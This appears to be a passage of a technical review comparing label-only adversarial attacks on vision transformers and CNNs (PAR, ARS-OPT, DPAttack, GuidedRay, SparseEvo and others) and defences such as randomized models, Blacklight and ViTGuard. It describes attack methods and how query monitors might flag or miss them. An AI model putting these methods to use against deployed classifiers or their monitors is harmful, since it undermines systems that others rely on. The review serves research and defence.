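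*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) proposes TEA, an attack that starts from a picture of the target class and blends it towards the original. TEA mostly leaves the edges of objects alone, because the model may rely on them to recognise the target class. It first blends the whole picture, then works on randomly sized patches where the two pictures still differ strongly. Unlike PAR, it can partly blend a patch.

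After 25 failures in a row, TEA switches to CGBA-H, a search that follows the geometry of the decision boundary. The switch happened after an average of 554 queries on a ViT and 602 on ResNet-50. The table gives the median L2 distances for CGBA-H over 1,000 image pairs, with and without running TEA first.

| Queries | ViT: CGBA-H | ViT: TEA, then CGBA-H | ResNet-50: CGBA-H | ResNet-50: TEA, then CGBA-H |
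|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49.4 | 38.5 | 58.8 | 41.1 |
| 2,500 | 32.6 | 28.1 | 39.7 | 29.7 |
| 5,000 | 18.6 | 18.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| 20,000 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

On the ViT, the head start reduced the median by 22% at 1,000 queries but by almost nothing at 5,000. On ResNet-50, the reduction was still 20% at 5,000 queries. PAR's advantage as a starting point may fade in a similar way, but it could do so after quite a different number of queries, because TEA's tests were targeted and started from photographs.

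### ViTs and CNNs under the strongest attack

Zhou and colleagues conclude that ViTs are not always more robust than CNNs against label-only attacks, because AdvViT+ succeeded less often on ResNet-50 (58%) than on DeiT-T (84%), DeiT-S (72%), Swin-T (70%) and DeiT-B (60%). But SurFree did better than AdvViT+ on ResNet-50, succeeding on 70% of images. A real attacker would use whichever attack works best, so it would be fairer to compare the models using the strongest attack on each.

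| Model | Strongest attack | Success at L2 of 5 | Best success without AdvViT or AdvViT+ | Smallest median L2 under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Sign-OPT | 85% | 85% | 0.43 |
| DeiT-T | AdvViT+ | 84% | 68% | 2.22 |
| DeiT-S | AdvViT+ | 72% | 60% | 3.38 |
| ResNet-50 | SurFree | 70% | 70% | 2.48 |
| Swin-T | AdvViT+ | 70% | 53% | 3.64 |
| DeiT-B | AdvViT+ | 60% | 59% | 3.82 |
| Swin-S | SurFree | 51% | 51% | 4.76 |
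| Swin-B | AdvViT+ and SurFree | 50% | 50% | 5.11 |

This comparison supports "not always", but only weakly. DeiT-T is the only transformer clearly easier to attack than ResNet-50, and it is level with VGG-16. DeiT-S and Swin-T are about level with ResNet-50, while the three larger transformers are harder to attack than either CNN. With 100 images, each rate is uncertain by roughly ±9 percentage points, so even the gap between DeiT-T and ResNet-50 is not much larger than chance could produce.

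DeiT-T is also much smaller than ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, and DeiT-T with ResNet-18, which the re-test does not include. For the pair of similar size, the success rates are almost equal at 70% and 72%, but the median distance is smaller on the CNN.

The fourth column supports a related claim by Zhou and colleagues that attacks designed for CNNs made ViTs look more robust than they are. Adding AdvViT and AdvViT+ raised the best success rate by 12 to 17 points on DeiT-T, DeiT-S and Swin-T. It made almost no difference on the three larger transformers, where SurFree already did as well or nearly as well.

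Two gaps in the reported data could change the ranking. The paper does not say whether every model classified all 100 images correctly before the attacks. If not, images that a model already misclassified may count as successful attacks, which would make the less accurate models look more vulnerable. The paper also gives only totals for each attack. An image is vulnerable if any of the eight attacks succeeds on it, and different attacks may succeed on different images, so the true rates could be higher than those in the table.

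### Later attacks with similar ingredients

Zhou and colleagues published AdvViT in *Applied Soft Computing* in 2025. Later attacks have used similar ideas, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Swaminathan and Akgün compare their attacks with PAR or AdvViT.

Liu and colleagues use a DCT of small blocks to choose a better starting direction for their attack, DPAttack. They measure how much each coefficient varies from block to block in the original image and draw random changes to the coefficients in proportion to that variation. DPAttack then keeps only the sign of the resulting change to each pixel value. Choosing the direction this way requires no queries. On ResNet-50, the decision boundary lay at an average L2 distance of 28.9 along these directions, compared with 49.4 for Gaussian noise, so noise that matches the image's frequency profile can also be a good start on a CNN.

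They also tested starting directions on a ViT with 500 queries. Combined with the search from ADBA, Gaussian noise succeeded on 52.5% of images and the frequency-based start on 75.5%. Changing every pixel value by the same amount in the same direction also reached 75.5%, so with that search the main advantage came from avoiding pixel-by-pixel noise, not from matching the picture's frequencies. DPAttack's own search made better use of the frequency-based start and reached 85.5%, against 75.5% from the uniform change.

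HardPatch, the attack by Ai and colleagues on models that answer in text, searches for sensitive squares and gradually changes the noise inside them. Unlike PAR, it starts with a clean picture and adds noise. It replaces the most sensitive square with random noise and submits slightly altered versions of that noise. Then it averages the alterations that moved the answer in the right direction and adds the result to the noise. If several rounds are not enough, it moves on to the next square. Such small improvements would seldom change a classifier's label, so label-only attacks on ViTs cannot use this method without a different way to compare candidates.

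## Other label-only searches tested on transformers

PAR and AdvViT both divide the image into squares, and Zhou and colleagues argue that these squares should match a ViT's model patches. Most of the label-only attacks from 2025 and 2026 do not use information about model patches. Several of these still work well on transformers, so a search does not seem to need that information to succeed on them.

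### Searching along a ray

Sign-OPT is a ray search. The attacker picks a direction θ from the original image, uses bisection to find the distance g(θ) at which the label changes, and adjusts θ to shorten that distance. The procedure does not depend on how the model processes the image.

Sign-OPT spends most of its queries on random tilts of θ, from which it estimates the best adjustment. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, worked out how accurate this estimate is. Let γ be the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient of g, d the number of pixel values and q the number of random directions, all perpendicular to one another. Then the average of γ² is

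E[γ²] = (2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d

This agrees with the cosine of about 0.03 given earlier for 200 directions on a 224-pixel image.

Prior-OPT also uses a surrogate model to suggest how to tilt θ. The attacker bisects along θ on the surrogate, which uses no queries to the target, and computes which tilt would bring the surrogate's boundary closer. Because the suggestion may be wrong for the target, Prior-OPT uses bisection on the target to measure how much a small tilt in that direction shortens the distance to the boundary. It does the same for the pooled random estimate and weights the two accordingly.

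If the suggestion has a cosine of α with the true gradient, the average squared cosine rises to about α² + (1 − α²) · E[γ²]. With α = 0.1, that is about 13 times the value without a surrogate. Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that uses fewer queries, checks only whether the suggestion helps. It gives the suggestion the same weight as each random direction, so with 200 directions, even a perfect suggestion yields a cosine of only 0.07.

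The table gives average L2 distances over 1,000 ImageNet images. The second surrogate was SENet-154 for attacks on ResNet-101, and ConViT, a transformer with some CNN-like behaviour, for attacks on the three transformers.

| Attack | Queries | ResNet-101 | ViT | Swin | GC ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1,000 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 86.4 | 57.9 |
| Sign-OPT | 5,000 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
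| Sign-OPT | 10,000 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 as surrogate | 1,000 | 18.4 | 42.8 | 69.4 | 50.5 |
| Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 as surrogate | 10,000 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 1,000 | 17.4 | 26.5 | 41.2 | 36.1 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 10,000 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

After 1,000 queries, Sign-OPT left 1.4 times as much noise on the plain ViT as on ResNet-101, but by 5,000 queries the gap had closed. Swin and GC ViT, which compute much of their attention within local windows, remained harder to attack. Fu and colleagues had instead found Swin easier to attack than a ViT with global attention when the attacker had full access to the model.

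A CNN surrogate helped far more against a CNN than against transformers. At 2,000 queries, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate reduced the average distance by 67% on ResNet-101, 26% on Swin, 19% on GC ViT and 10% on the plain ViT. The 67% is a best case because ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are closely related. By 10,000 queries on the ViT, Prior-OPT with this surrogate was slightly worse than Sign-OPT without one. Adding ConViT, a transformer, as a second surrogate brought the reduction at 2,000 queries to at least 55% on all three transformers. An attacker who uses a surrogate therefore benefits from knowing that the target is a transformer, but doesn't need to know its patch size.

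In targeted attacks on the ViT, even two surrogates helped Prior-OPT only briefly. After 20,000 queries, its average distance was 12.7, compared with 8.3 for Sign-OPT.

### Better steps from the same queries

Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT use each gradient estimate once and then discard it. Xu and colleagues instead keep a second direction, m, which accumulates earlier estimates. Their attack, ARS-OPT, looks ahead to a point between the current direction and m:

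θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm

It estimates the gradient there and updates both directions. An estimate from 200 random directions recovers less than a thousandth of the true gradient on average, so the update to m multiplies the estimate by about 1,180 to compensate. The update to θ uses the estimate without this correction.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of ARS-OPT, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, which may not hold for a neural network, so the experiments matter more. After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT left 27% less noise than Sign-OPT on Swin but 6% more on Inception-v4, a CNN.

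Xu and colleagues also tested a simpler change, restricting the random directions to a subspace of 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number for a 224-pixel image. The average distance after 10,000 queries fell from 7.21 to 3.99 on Swin and from 9.30 to 3.92 on Inception-v4. Swin gained less than Inception-v4, a CNN, which is evidence against the idea that smaller search spaces help mainly because ViTs respond to coarse noise. On Swin, the restricted search also beat the full-space search that used ResNet-50 as a surrogate (5.01).

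Choosing a better step size also gets more from each estimate. *TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) combines the current direction with the normal, which points straight at the decision boundary. On a curved boundary, giving more weight to the normal first shortens the distance to the boundary and then lengthens it. TtBA uses bisection to find the weight at which the distance returns to its original value, then uses two thirds of that weight. Half would be best if the distance fell and rose symmetrically, so using two thirds implies that it falls more slowly than it rises.

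Wang and colleagues report that TtBA beat competing attacks on most of the datasets and models they tried. But when Liu and colleagues re-tested it with 1,000 queries and changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value, TtBA fooled ResNet-50 on 32.5% of 200 images and ViT-B/32 on 41.0%, while RayS reached 89.5% and 71.0%. This limit suits RayS, which was designed for it, and Liu and colleagues did not include TtBA in their L2 test.

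### Choosing signs instead of deleting noise

RayS changes every pixel value by the same amount r and chooses only whether each one goes up or down. It splits the list of values into halves, reverses the direction of change in each half in turn, and keeps a reversal if the label then changes at a smaller r. It repeats this with quarters, then eighths, and so on.

DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, follows the same schedule but cuts the pattern in different places. Its starting pattern contains runs of neighbouring values with the same sign. A fixed cut can group a run that has the right sign with one that has the wrong sign, and flipping both gains little, so DPAttack cuts only between runs. With frequency blocks 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image has about 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs, compared with 150,528 separate values.

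Liu and colleagues' proof that this beats fixed cuts at every query has a faulty step. They argue that neighbouring runs have opposite signs, so their contributions must partly cancel when an attack flips them together. But cancellation depends on whether each run's sign agrees with the true gradient, not on the sign itself. If the starting pattern has the wrong sign on both runs, flipping them together gains more than flipping either one alone.

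In experiments, searching by runs gave DPAttack a lead of ten percentage points over ADBA's search on a ViT when both started from the frequency-based pattern. It made almost no difference when the attack started from another photograph (76.5% and 76.0%).

Runs also helped when the attack started from Gaussian noise, raising success by 18 points to 70.5%, which is surprising because Gaussian noise has hardly any long runs to preserve. The published algorithm sorts the values by sign before it groups them, which may explain the gain. The first two flips would then produce one image that is brighter almost everywhere and one that is darker, and such a uniform change is a good starting direction by itself.

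Liu and colleagues found that blocks 4 pixels wide worked best on ViT-B/32, although its patches are 32 pixels wide and the tests included blocks of that width. Blocks 16 pixels wide worked best on an adversarially trained CNN. The differences were small, and they give no reason to match the blocks to the model's patches.

DPAttack and PAR both work from coarse to fine and keep only the changes that pass a label test. PAR searches for squares whose noise contributes little and deletes that noise. Each deletion lowers the L2 distance at once but usually leaves the largest change to any single value the same. DPAttack searches for groups whose noise has the wrong signs and flips them. After a flip, every value still differs from the original by r, so neither measure improves until the new signs allow a smaller r.

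The two schedules also use their queries differently. PAR divides only the squares it could not clean, so a successful deletion saves later queries. DPAttack re-examines the whole image at each level, with twice as many groups each time, and its first six levels take at least 126 queries. Half of its successful attacks on ViT-B/32 needed 105 or fewer, so a good starting pattern and a few very coarse corrections were often enough. Those corrections used groups of roughly 2,350 values or more, three times as many as a 16-pixel model patch holds.

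### Finding a first direction for a targeted attack

In a targeted attack, most sign patterns never reach the chosen class at any strength. GuidedRay, by Yuan and colleagues, concentrates on this problem. Untargeted attacks rarely face it, because almost any change produces a wrong label if it is strong enough.

The attacker needs at least one picture of the target class. GuidedRay rotates it, crops it, changes its colours or adds noise, then records whether each pixel value in the altered picture is higher or lower than in the image under attack. These signs form a candidate direction, which GuidedRay tests with a single query at the same L2 distance from the image under attack as the altered picture. If the model returns the target label, GuidedRay reduces the distance by bisection and passes the direction to RayS. Otherwise, it tries another alteration.

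A diverse set of candidate directions is more likely to contain a usable one. On CIFAR-10, a set of 200 diverse directions did so 98% of the time, compared with 73% for a set of 200 similar ones.

In targeted attacks on DenseNet-121, a CNN, GuidedRay succeeded on 24.6% of ImageNet pictures within 1,000 queries, compared with 18.3% for HopSkipJump and none for RayS. With 30 pictures of the target class instead of one, GuidedRay reached 50.9%. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.2, or 51 steps out of 255, so the noise could be plainly visible. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, GuidedRay and RayS performed about equally.

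Yuan and colleagues report that a single query confirmed 47.2% of directions from unaltered target pictures on ImageNet. That figure cannot describe the same conditions as their other supporting figures. When they tested 200 distances along each such direction, only 10.1% reached the target class, and the full GuidedRay start-up found a usable direction for only 42.0% of images within 10,000 queries. The 200-distance scan clipped pixel values to the valid range, but the formula for the one-query test does not, which may explain some of the difference.

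GuidedRay's victims were all CNNs, so its value against transformers is unknown.

### Whether transformers still cost more

The table compares CNNs with transformers for each recent attack, using the same budget and measure within each row. For ARS-OPT, it gives the typical change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, because Inception-v4 takes larger images than Swin, which makes their raw L2 distances not comparable.

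| Attack | Measure and budget | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | Average L2 distance, 10,000 queries | ResNet-101: 2.0 | ViT: 3.6 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller subspace | Typical change, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4: 1.9 steps | Swin: 2.6 steps |
| ARS-OPT, smaller subspace, targeted | Typical change, 20,000 queries | Inception-v4: 3.6 steps | Swin: 2.5 steps |
| TtBA | Success within 0.05 per value, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50: 32.5% | ViT-B/32: 41.0% |
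| DPAttack | Success within 0.05 per value, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50: 97.5% | ViT-B/32: 92.5% |
| DPAttack | Success within an L2 distance of 5, 5,000 queries | ResNet-50: 63.5% | ViT-B/32: 62.0% |
| GuidedRay, targeted | Success within 0.2 per value, 1,000 queries | DenseNet-121: 24.6% | Not tested |

Transformers are usually still harder to attack than CNNs, but the difference is often modest and sometimes reverses. It is clearest in the number of queries. With a budget of 5,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on practically every image for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but it needed a median of 39 queries on the CNN and 105 on the ViT. ADBA needed 102 and 181, respectively.

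Under an L2 limit of 5, the best attack on each model succeeded on 67.5% of images for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and 62.0% for ViT-B/32. With 200 images per model, that gap could be due to chance. In the same test, HopSkipJump succeeded on 29.5% of images for the ViT and 10.0% for ResNet-50. This is poor evidence that the ViT is weaker, because HopSkipJump's success rate on ResNet-50 barely rose between 500 and 5,000 queries, which suggests its settings were unsuitable. Liu and colleagues had tuned its batch size for small numbers of queries.

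Their tests on more models show how much the results depend on the choice of CNN. The table gives success rates for the version of DPAttack that picks a block width for each image, with each value changed by at most 0.05.

| Model | Type | DPAttack, 50 queries | DPAttack, 500 queries | ADBA, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 55.0% | 92.0% | 87.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 49.5% | 92.0% | 89.0% |
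| RegNet-X-8GF | CNN | 65.0% | 91.0% | 88.0% |
| Inception-v3 | CNN | 48.5% | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | CNN | 44.5% | 85.0% | 85.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 30.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CNN | 18.5% | 68.0% | 72.5% |
| SwinV2-T | Transformer | 18.5% | 67.5% | 52.0% |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 18.5% | 62.0% | 49.5% |

ConvNeXt is a CNN that borrows architectural ideas and training methods from transformers. It resisted DPAttack about as well as SwinV2-T and better than ViT-B/32. Part of transformers' apparent advantage over ResNet-50 may therefore come from newer training methods and design details that CNNs can also use.

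ConvNeXt seems at least 20 percentage points easier to fool than SwinV2-T and DeiT-B under ADBA, but the gap is 6 points or less under DPAttack, which uses no information about the models' patches. This supports Zhou and colleagues' view that older searches make transformers look more robust than they are.

Very large transformers can resist a search that uses no surrogate. Xu and colleagues attacked a version of CLIP built on the large ViT-L/14. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions. After 10,000 queries, the average distance was still 35.7 with Sign-OPT and 24.0 with ARS-OPT. With ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates, the accelerated attack reduced it to 8.4. The test included no CLIP model built on a CNN, so the resistance may come from CLIP's training or the model's size rather than its transformer architecture.

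### Attacks that restore single pixels

Two label-only sparse attacks, Pointwise and SparseEvo, closely resemble PAR. Pointwise (Schott and colleagues, 2019) starts from a misclassified image and restores pixels to their original values one at a time. It keeps a restoration if the label stays wrong and undoes it otherwise. PAR does the same with squares of pixels. One pass of Pointwise takes one query per pixel, or 50,176 for a 224-pixel image, while PAR can restore 3,136 pixels with its first query. In *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022) found Pointwise effective for untargeted attacks on small images but far too slow for large images and targeted attacks.

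Their own attack, SparseEvo, evolves a mask v with one entry per pixel. A 0 means that the pixel has its original colour, and a 1 means that it has the colour of a starting image x₀, which in a targeted attack is a picture of the target class:

x̃ = (1 − v) ⊙ x + v ⊙ x₀

SparseEvo keeps a small population of masks. In each round, it combines the best mask with two others chosen at random, alters a fraction of the 1s in the result, and submits the corresponding image. The new mask replaces the worst one in the population if it scores better. One query can therefore test changes to many scattered pixels. Combining masks also lets the search revisit choices already made in one mask, whereas PAR never puts back noise it has deleted.

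Vo and colleagues tested SparseEvo on ResNet-50 and a ViT. In one example, altering 78 pixels changed the predicted label from traffic light to street sign. Benz and colleagues and Aldahdooh and colleagues had both studied ViTs under label-only attack in 2021, although Vo and colleagues state in their abstract that nobody had yet done so. It would be more accurate to say that theirs was the first label-only test of a ViT to count changed pixels.

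Counting changed pixels can rank images quite differently from L2 distance. If 78 pixels go from black to white, the L2 distance is √(78 × 3) ≈ 15.3, but 99.8% of the image is untouched. Faint noise that covers all 50,176 pixels can have an L2 distance of only 5. For an attack that minimizes the number of changed pixels, restoring a pixel that is off by one step helps as much as restoring one that is off by 200, whereas PAR removes the strongest noise first.

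Deleting noise reduces both the number of altered pixels and the L2 distance. On a typical image for ViT-S/16, PAR left noise on about 2.5% of the pixels, or roughly 1,250. The Boundary Attack, by contrast, can reach a small L2 distance while nearly every pixel remains altered. Vo and colleagues tried to make several L2 attacks sparse by keeping only a limited number of the changed pixels, but this did not work well.

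### One visible rectangle

*Query-Efficient Decision-Based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes DevoPatch, which searches for a single patch instead of scattered pixels. The patch is a rectangle cut from a picture of the target class and pasted onto the original. An evolutionary search moves the two corner points that define the rectangle to make it as small as possible while the model still returns the target label. The researchers tested DevoPatch on ViTs, MLP models and CNNs.

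Using corner points reduces the search space to about 635 million rectangles for a 224 × 224 image, compared with 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ masks for SparseEvo. But the attack can succeed only if a single rectangle contains enough evidence for the target class. PAR's targeted attack also leaves parts of a target-class picture on the original, although these can be separate squares in different places.

DevoPatch is designed to minimise the patch's area but not to hide the patch. The result is more like a sticker than the faint noise L2 attacks are meant to produce, although the attacker makes each patch for a single picture.

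### Where PAR fits among these attacks

Ma et al., Xu et al., Liu et al. and Yuan et al. do not include PAR in their comparisons, either as a competing attack or as a starting point. SparseEvo could not have included PAR because it appeared earlier.

PAR and ARS-OPT can be compared indirectly through SurFree. On ViT-S/16, PAR's median distance was about the same as SurFree's after 1,000 queries. On Swin, ARS-OPT in the smaller subspace left a third less noise than SurFree after 2,000 queries and 69% less after 10,000. PAR alone would probably trail attacks like ARS-OPT at these budgets, since it stops after a few hundred queries. Only a direct test can show whether PAR would still give them a useful head start.

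Ray searches could start from PAR's final image without any changes. The line from the original to that image is a valid direction, with zeros wherever PAR has removed the noise. When Shi and colleagues ran Sign-OPT this way, it barely improved on PAR's result, but they stopped at 1,000 queries. The search's random tilts of the direction also put some noise back into the squares PAR had cleaned.

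RayS, DPAttack and GuidedRay cannot use the clean squares because their search directions contain only +1 and −1. DPAttack and GuidedRay change any zero in a starting direction to +1, which would brighten every square that PAR had cleaned. An attack that also allowed zeros could flip the noise in some regions and remove it in others, but none of these papers tests one.

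## How random answers and query monitoring affect the search

The searches described so far rely on a model that always returns the same label for the same image and keeps no record of earlier queries, but a defender can change either condition. Shi and colleagues ran PAR only on undefended models, and none of the defence papers discussed here reports results against it. We therefore have to infer from PAR's rules how it would probably behave under these defences.

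### Randomness inside a vision transformer

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, propose three ways to make a ViT's answers vary from one query to the next:

- The model shuffles the position vectors of a few random patches, which has the same effect as moving those patches around the picture.
- It leaves out a few random patches.
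- It deletes random entries from the q and k vectors before it computes attention.

None of these changes requires retraining. The researchers applied the first two to between 1% and 10% of the patches, so the mildest setting affects about two of 196. The table shows how often Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, failed against each defence.

| Model | Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Square Attack fails |
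|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 75.86% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Random resizing and padding | 75.22% | 78.5% |
| ViT-Small | None | 81.40% | 1.2% |
| ViT-Small | Small noise on the input | 81.38% | 72.0% |
| ViT-Small | Random resizing and padding | 80.97% | 89.5% |
| ViT-Small | Dropped patches | 81.39% | 90.6% |
| ViT-Small | Shuffled positions | 81.40% | 92.6% |
| ViT-Small | Thinned attention vectors | 80.98% | 95.4% |

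The protection lowers ViT-Small's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On ViT-Tiny, the new methods did not clearly beat an older one. Thinned attention vectors stopped 72.1% of attacks at 74.55% accuracy, while noise added to the model's internal values stopped 72.2% at 74.81%.

These failure rates come from running Square Attack for only 100 iterations. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, allowed it 10,000 queries. Their defence, which adds Gaussian noise to a model's hidden features, lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Under attack, the defended ViT still classified 60.2% of images correctly, DeiT 69.1% and ResNet-50 36.0%. The attack reduced the accuracy of the undefended ViT and DeiT to zero.

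There is less evidence on label-only attacks. Plots on a conference poster by Gu and colleagues show failure rates of roughly 30% to 60% for HopSkipJump on defended ViTs, compared with 90% to 98% for Square Attack. The plots omit the undefended model, so they do not show how much of HopSkipJump's failure was due to the randomness.

Nguyen and colleagues tested label-only attacks only on CNNs, using CIFAR-10. Under SignFlip, which flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel changes, VGG-19's accuracy was 6.4% without a defence, 76.5% with noise added to its features and 86.0% with noise added to its input. The two defences lowered clean accuracy by nearly three percentage points, more than in the ImageNet tests.

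Some defences alter the scores but not the label, and these should not affect PAR. One of them, AAA, left VGG-19 with 5.7% accuracy under SignFlip, slightly less than with no defence. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), another defence against score-based attacks, rescales the model's outputs, and multiplying every score by the same positive number cannot change which one is largest.

### What an unreliable label does to PAR

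The effects on PAR described here are derivations, not measured results. On a randomised model, PAR can misjudge a deletion in two ways.

A false failure occurs when the image would normally stay misclassified but the model happens to return the correct label. PAR then keeps the noise and uses up to four extra queries to test the square's quarters in the next round. If this happens in the last round, the noise stays.

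A false success does more damage. It occurs when a deletion would normally restore the correct label, but the model happens to return a wrong one. PAR then accepts an image that no longer reliably fools the model, and it never puts noise back. Later deletions start from this image, and most will fail because removing more noise rarely restores the misclassification.

The L2 distance falls after a false success just as it does after a real one, so it would not reveal the problem. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack on a random model as successful only if the model's average output is wrong. Without that check, an experimenter would report a small distance for PAR on an image that the model still classifies correctly on average.

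If each of n failing deletions independently has a chance p of a false success, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 200 failing deletions and p = 1% for each, the probability is 87%. It falls to 70% with 120 failures, roughly the number in a typical search on ViT-S/16, and to 18% with 200 failures and p = 0.1%.

In practice, p would vary between deletions. Nguyen and colleagues show that the model's noise is most likely to change the answer when the input is close to the decision boundary. Suppose the noise shifts the model's margin by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. A deletion that lands 2.33σ inside the correct region then has a 1% chance of a false success, and one that lands σ inside has a 16% chance. Twelve deletions of the second kind carry about the same risk of at least one false success as 200 of the first.

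A false success close to the boundary is also less harmful because the resulting image still fools the model some of the time (about one query in six in the 16% case).

Gu and colleagues argue that randomness makes a search behave almost like a random walk. PAR would instead drift in one direction, because every mistaken acceptance moves the image closer to the original. A single wrong label should affect HopSkipJump less when it estimates a direction, because it averages at least 100 probes, but one wrong label can still cause an error in its bisection.

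Dropping patches could be especially effective against PAR's finished images, because their noise is confined to a few squares. Suppose the noise lies in ten model patches and the misclassification needs all ten. If the model drops each patch with a probability of 1%, it loses at least one of the ten on about 10% of queries. If the probability is 10%, it loses at least one on about 65% of queries. If the noise were spread over the whole picture, the misclassification would depend less on any one patch.

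An attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, but this uses up the query budget. Nguyen and colleagues ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries against VGG-19 with noisy features on CIFAR-10. The model kept 58.4% accuracy when the attack sent each query once and 23.1% when it sent each query ten times. Repeated queries are also the easiest kind for a defender to notice.

### Monitoring the history of queries

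*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects attacks by looking for near-duplicates among recent queries. A search for adversarial noise requires submitting many almost identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do.

Blacklight first rounds the pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, in steps of 50, so that faint changes mostly disappear. It then arranges the image as one row of values and slides a window along it. For ImageNet pictures, the window is 50 values wide. A hash function turns the contents of each window into a number that looks random and is hard to reverse. A secret value mixed into the hash prevents outsiders from predicting the result. The 50 highest-ranked hashes form the image's fingerprint, and Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of them match a stored fingerprint.

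PAR's queries should be easy to match. Each one differs from the current image in a single square, and PAR never redraws the noise outside that square, so even heavy noise there produces the same hashes from one query to the next.

Deleting the noise in a 56-pixel square of a 224-pixel image changes 8% to 12% of the windows, depending on how the program orders the colour values, so more than 40 of the 50 hashes should still match on average. Deleting it in a 7-pixel square changes fewer than 1% of the windows. By this calculation, Blacklight would probably flag PAR's first deletion, because the starting image is already in the history. If the defender refused to answer flagged queries, PAR would be left with its starting noise.

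In the Blacklight paper's tests of targeted attacks on ImageNet, Blacklight detected the Boundary Attack after an average of 48 queries and HopSkipJump after an average of 7. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries when the defender rejected every query Blacklight flagged.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, re-tested Blacklight on a mixture that included camera stills, which resemble one another even when there is no attack. They also propose a two-stage monitor. Once it finds at least 15 similar queries, it tracks the model's score across them for the class predicted on the first query. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to be correlated over time. The defender can run this test even when users see only labels.

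The table gives the share of queries that each monitor flagged on ImageNet. The last column gives the rates from the Boundary and HopSkipJump tests where they differ.

| Monitor | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | Harmless queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, original test | 94.9% | 98.3% | Below 0.1% |
| Blacklight, re-test | 83% | 98% | 49% and 37% |
| Blacklight, tuned in the re-test | 42% | 50% | 0% |
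| Two-stage monitor | 98% | 100% | 9% and 4% |

Lee and colleagues attribute most of Blacklight's false alarms to the camera stills. But the stills made up only 2,000 of the 7,000 harmless images (29%), so Blacklight must also have flagged many ordinary photographs to reach a false-alarm rate of 49%. That conflicts with Blacklight's original result. Lee and colleagues also define their rates in two incompatible ways, so the exact figures are uncertain.

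The two-stage monitor needed up to 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet. That is early in a search of several thousand queries but late for PAR, which removes much of its noise in the first few dozen. A monitor that reacts to the first near-duplicate would work better against PAR but raise more false alarms.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, link each new query to the most similar earlier one and use the shape of the resulting graph to detect attacks. They report false alarms on 0.04% of harmless queries. PAR should produce a distinctive graph, with failed deletions clustering around the current image and each success starting a new cluster. Claims that recent monitors offer complete protection are disputed. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found weaknesses in several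 monitors, though adding random changes to the input made them more robust.

### Checking a finished image through the model's attention

A defender can also examine each image without a query history. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) hides a random half of the image's patches and uses a second transformer to fill them in from the rest. That transformer was trained only on clean images, so it tends to replace adversarial noise with ordinary content.

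The target ViT then processes both the submitted image and the reconstruction. One detector compares how much attention the class token gives to each patch, and the other compares the class token's vector. ViTGuard flags the image if the L2 distance between the two versions exceeds a threshold.

The next table gives results for a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches on Tiny-ImageNet. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

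| Attack | Attention detector: AUC | Class-token detector: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, full access | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| C&W, full access | 0.942 | 0.989 |
| SGM, transferred from a ResNet | 0.909 | 0.963 |
| Patch-Fool, four noisy patches | 0.994 | 0.780 |

Sun and colleagues reconstructed the whole image in two passes for patch attacks but only half of it for other attacks. A single pass would miss all four noisy patches about 6% of the time. A defender who does not know the attack in advance would have to make both passes every time. Each pass takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 for classification.

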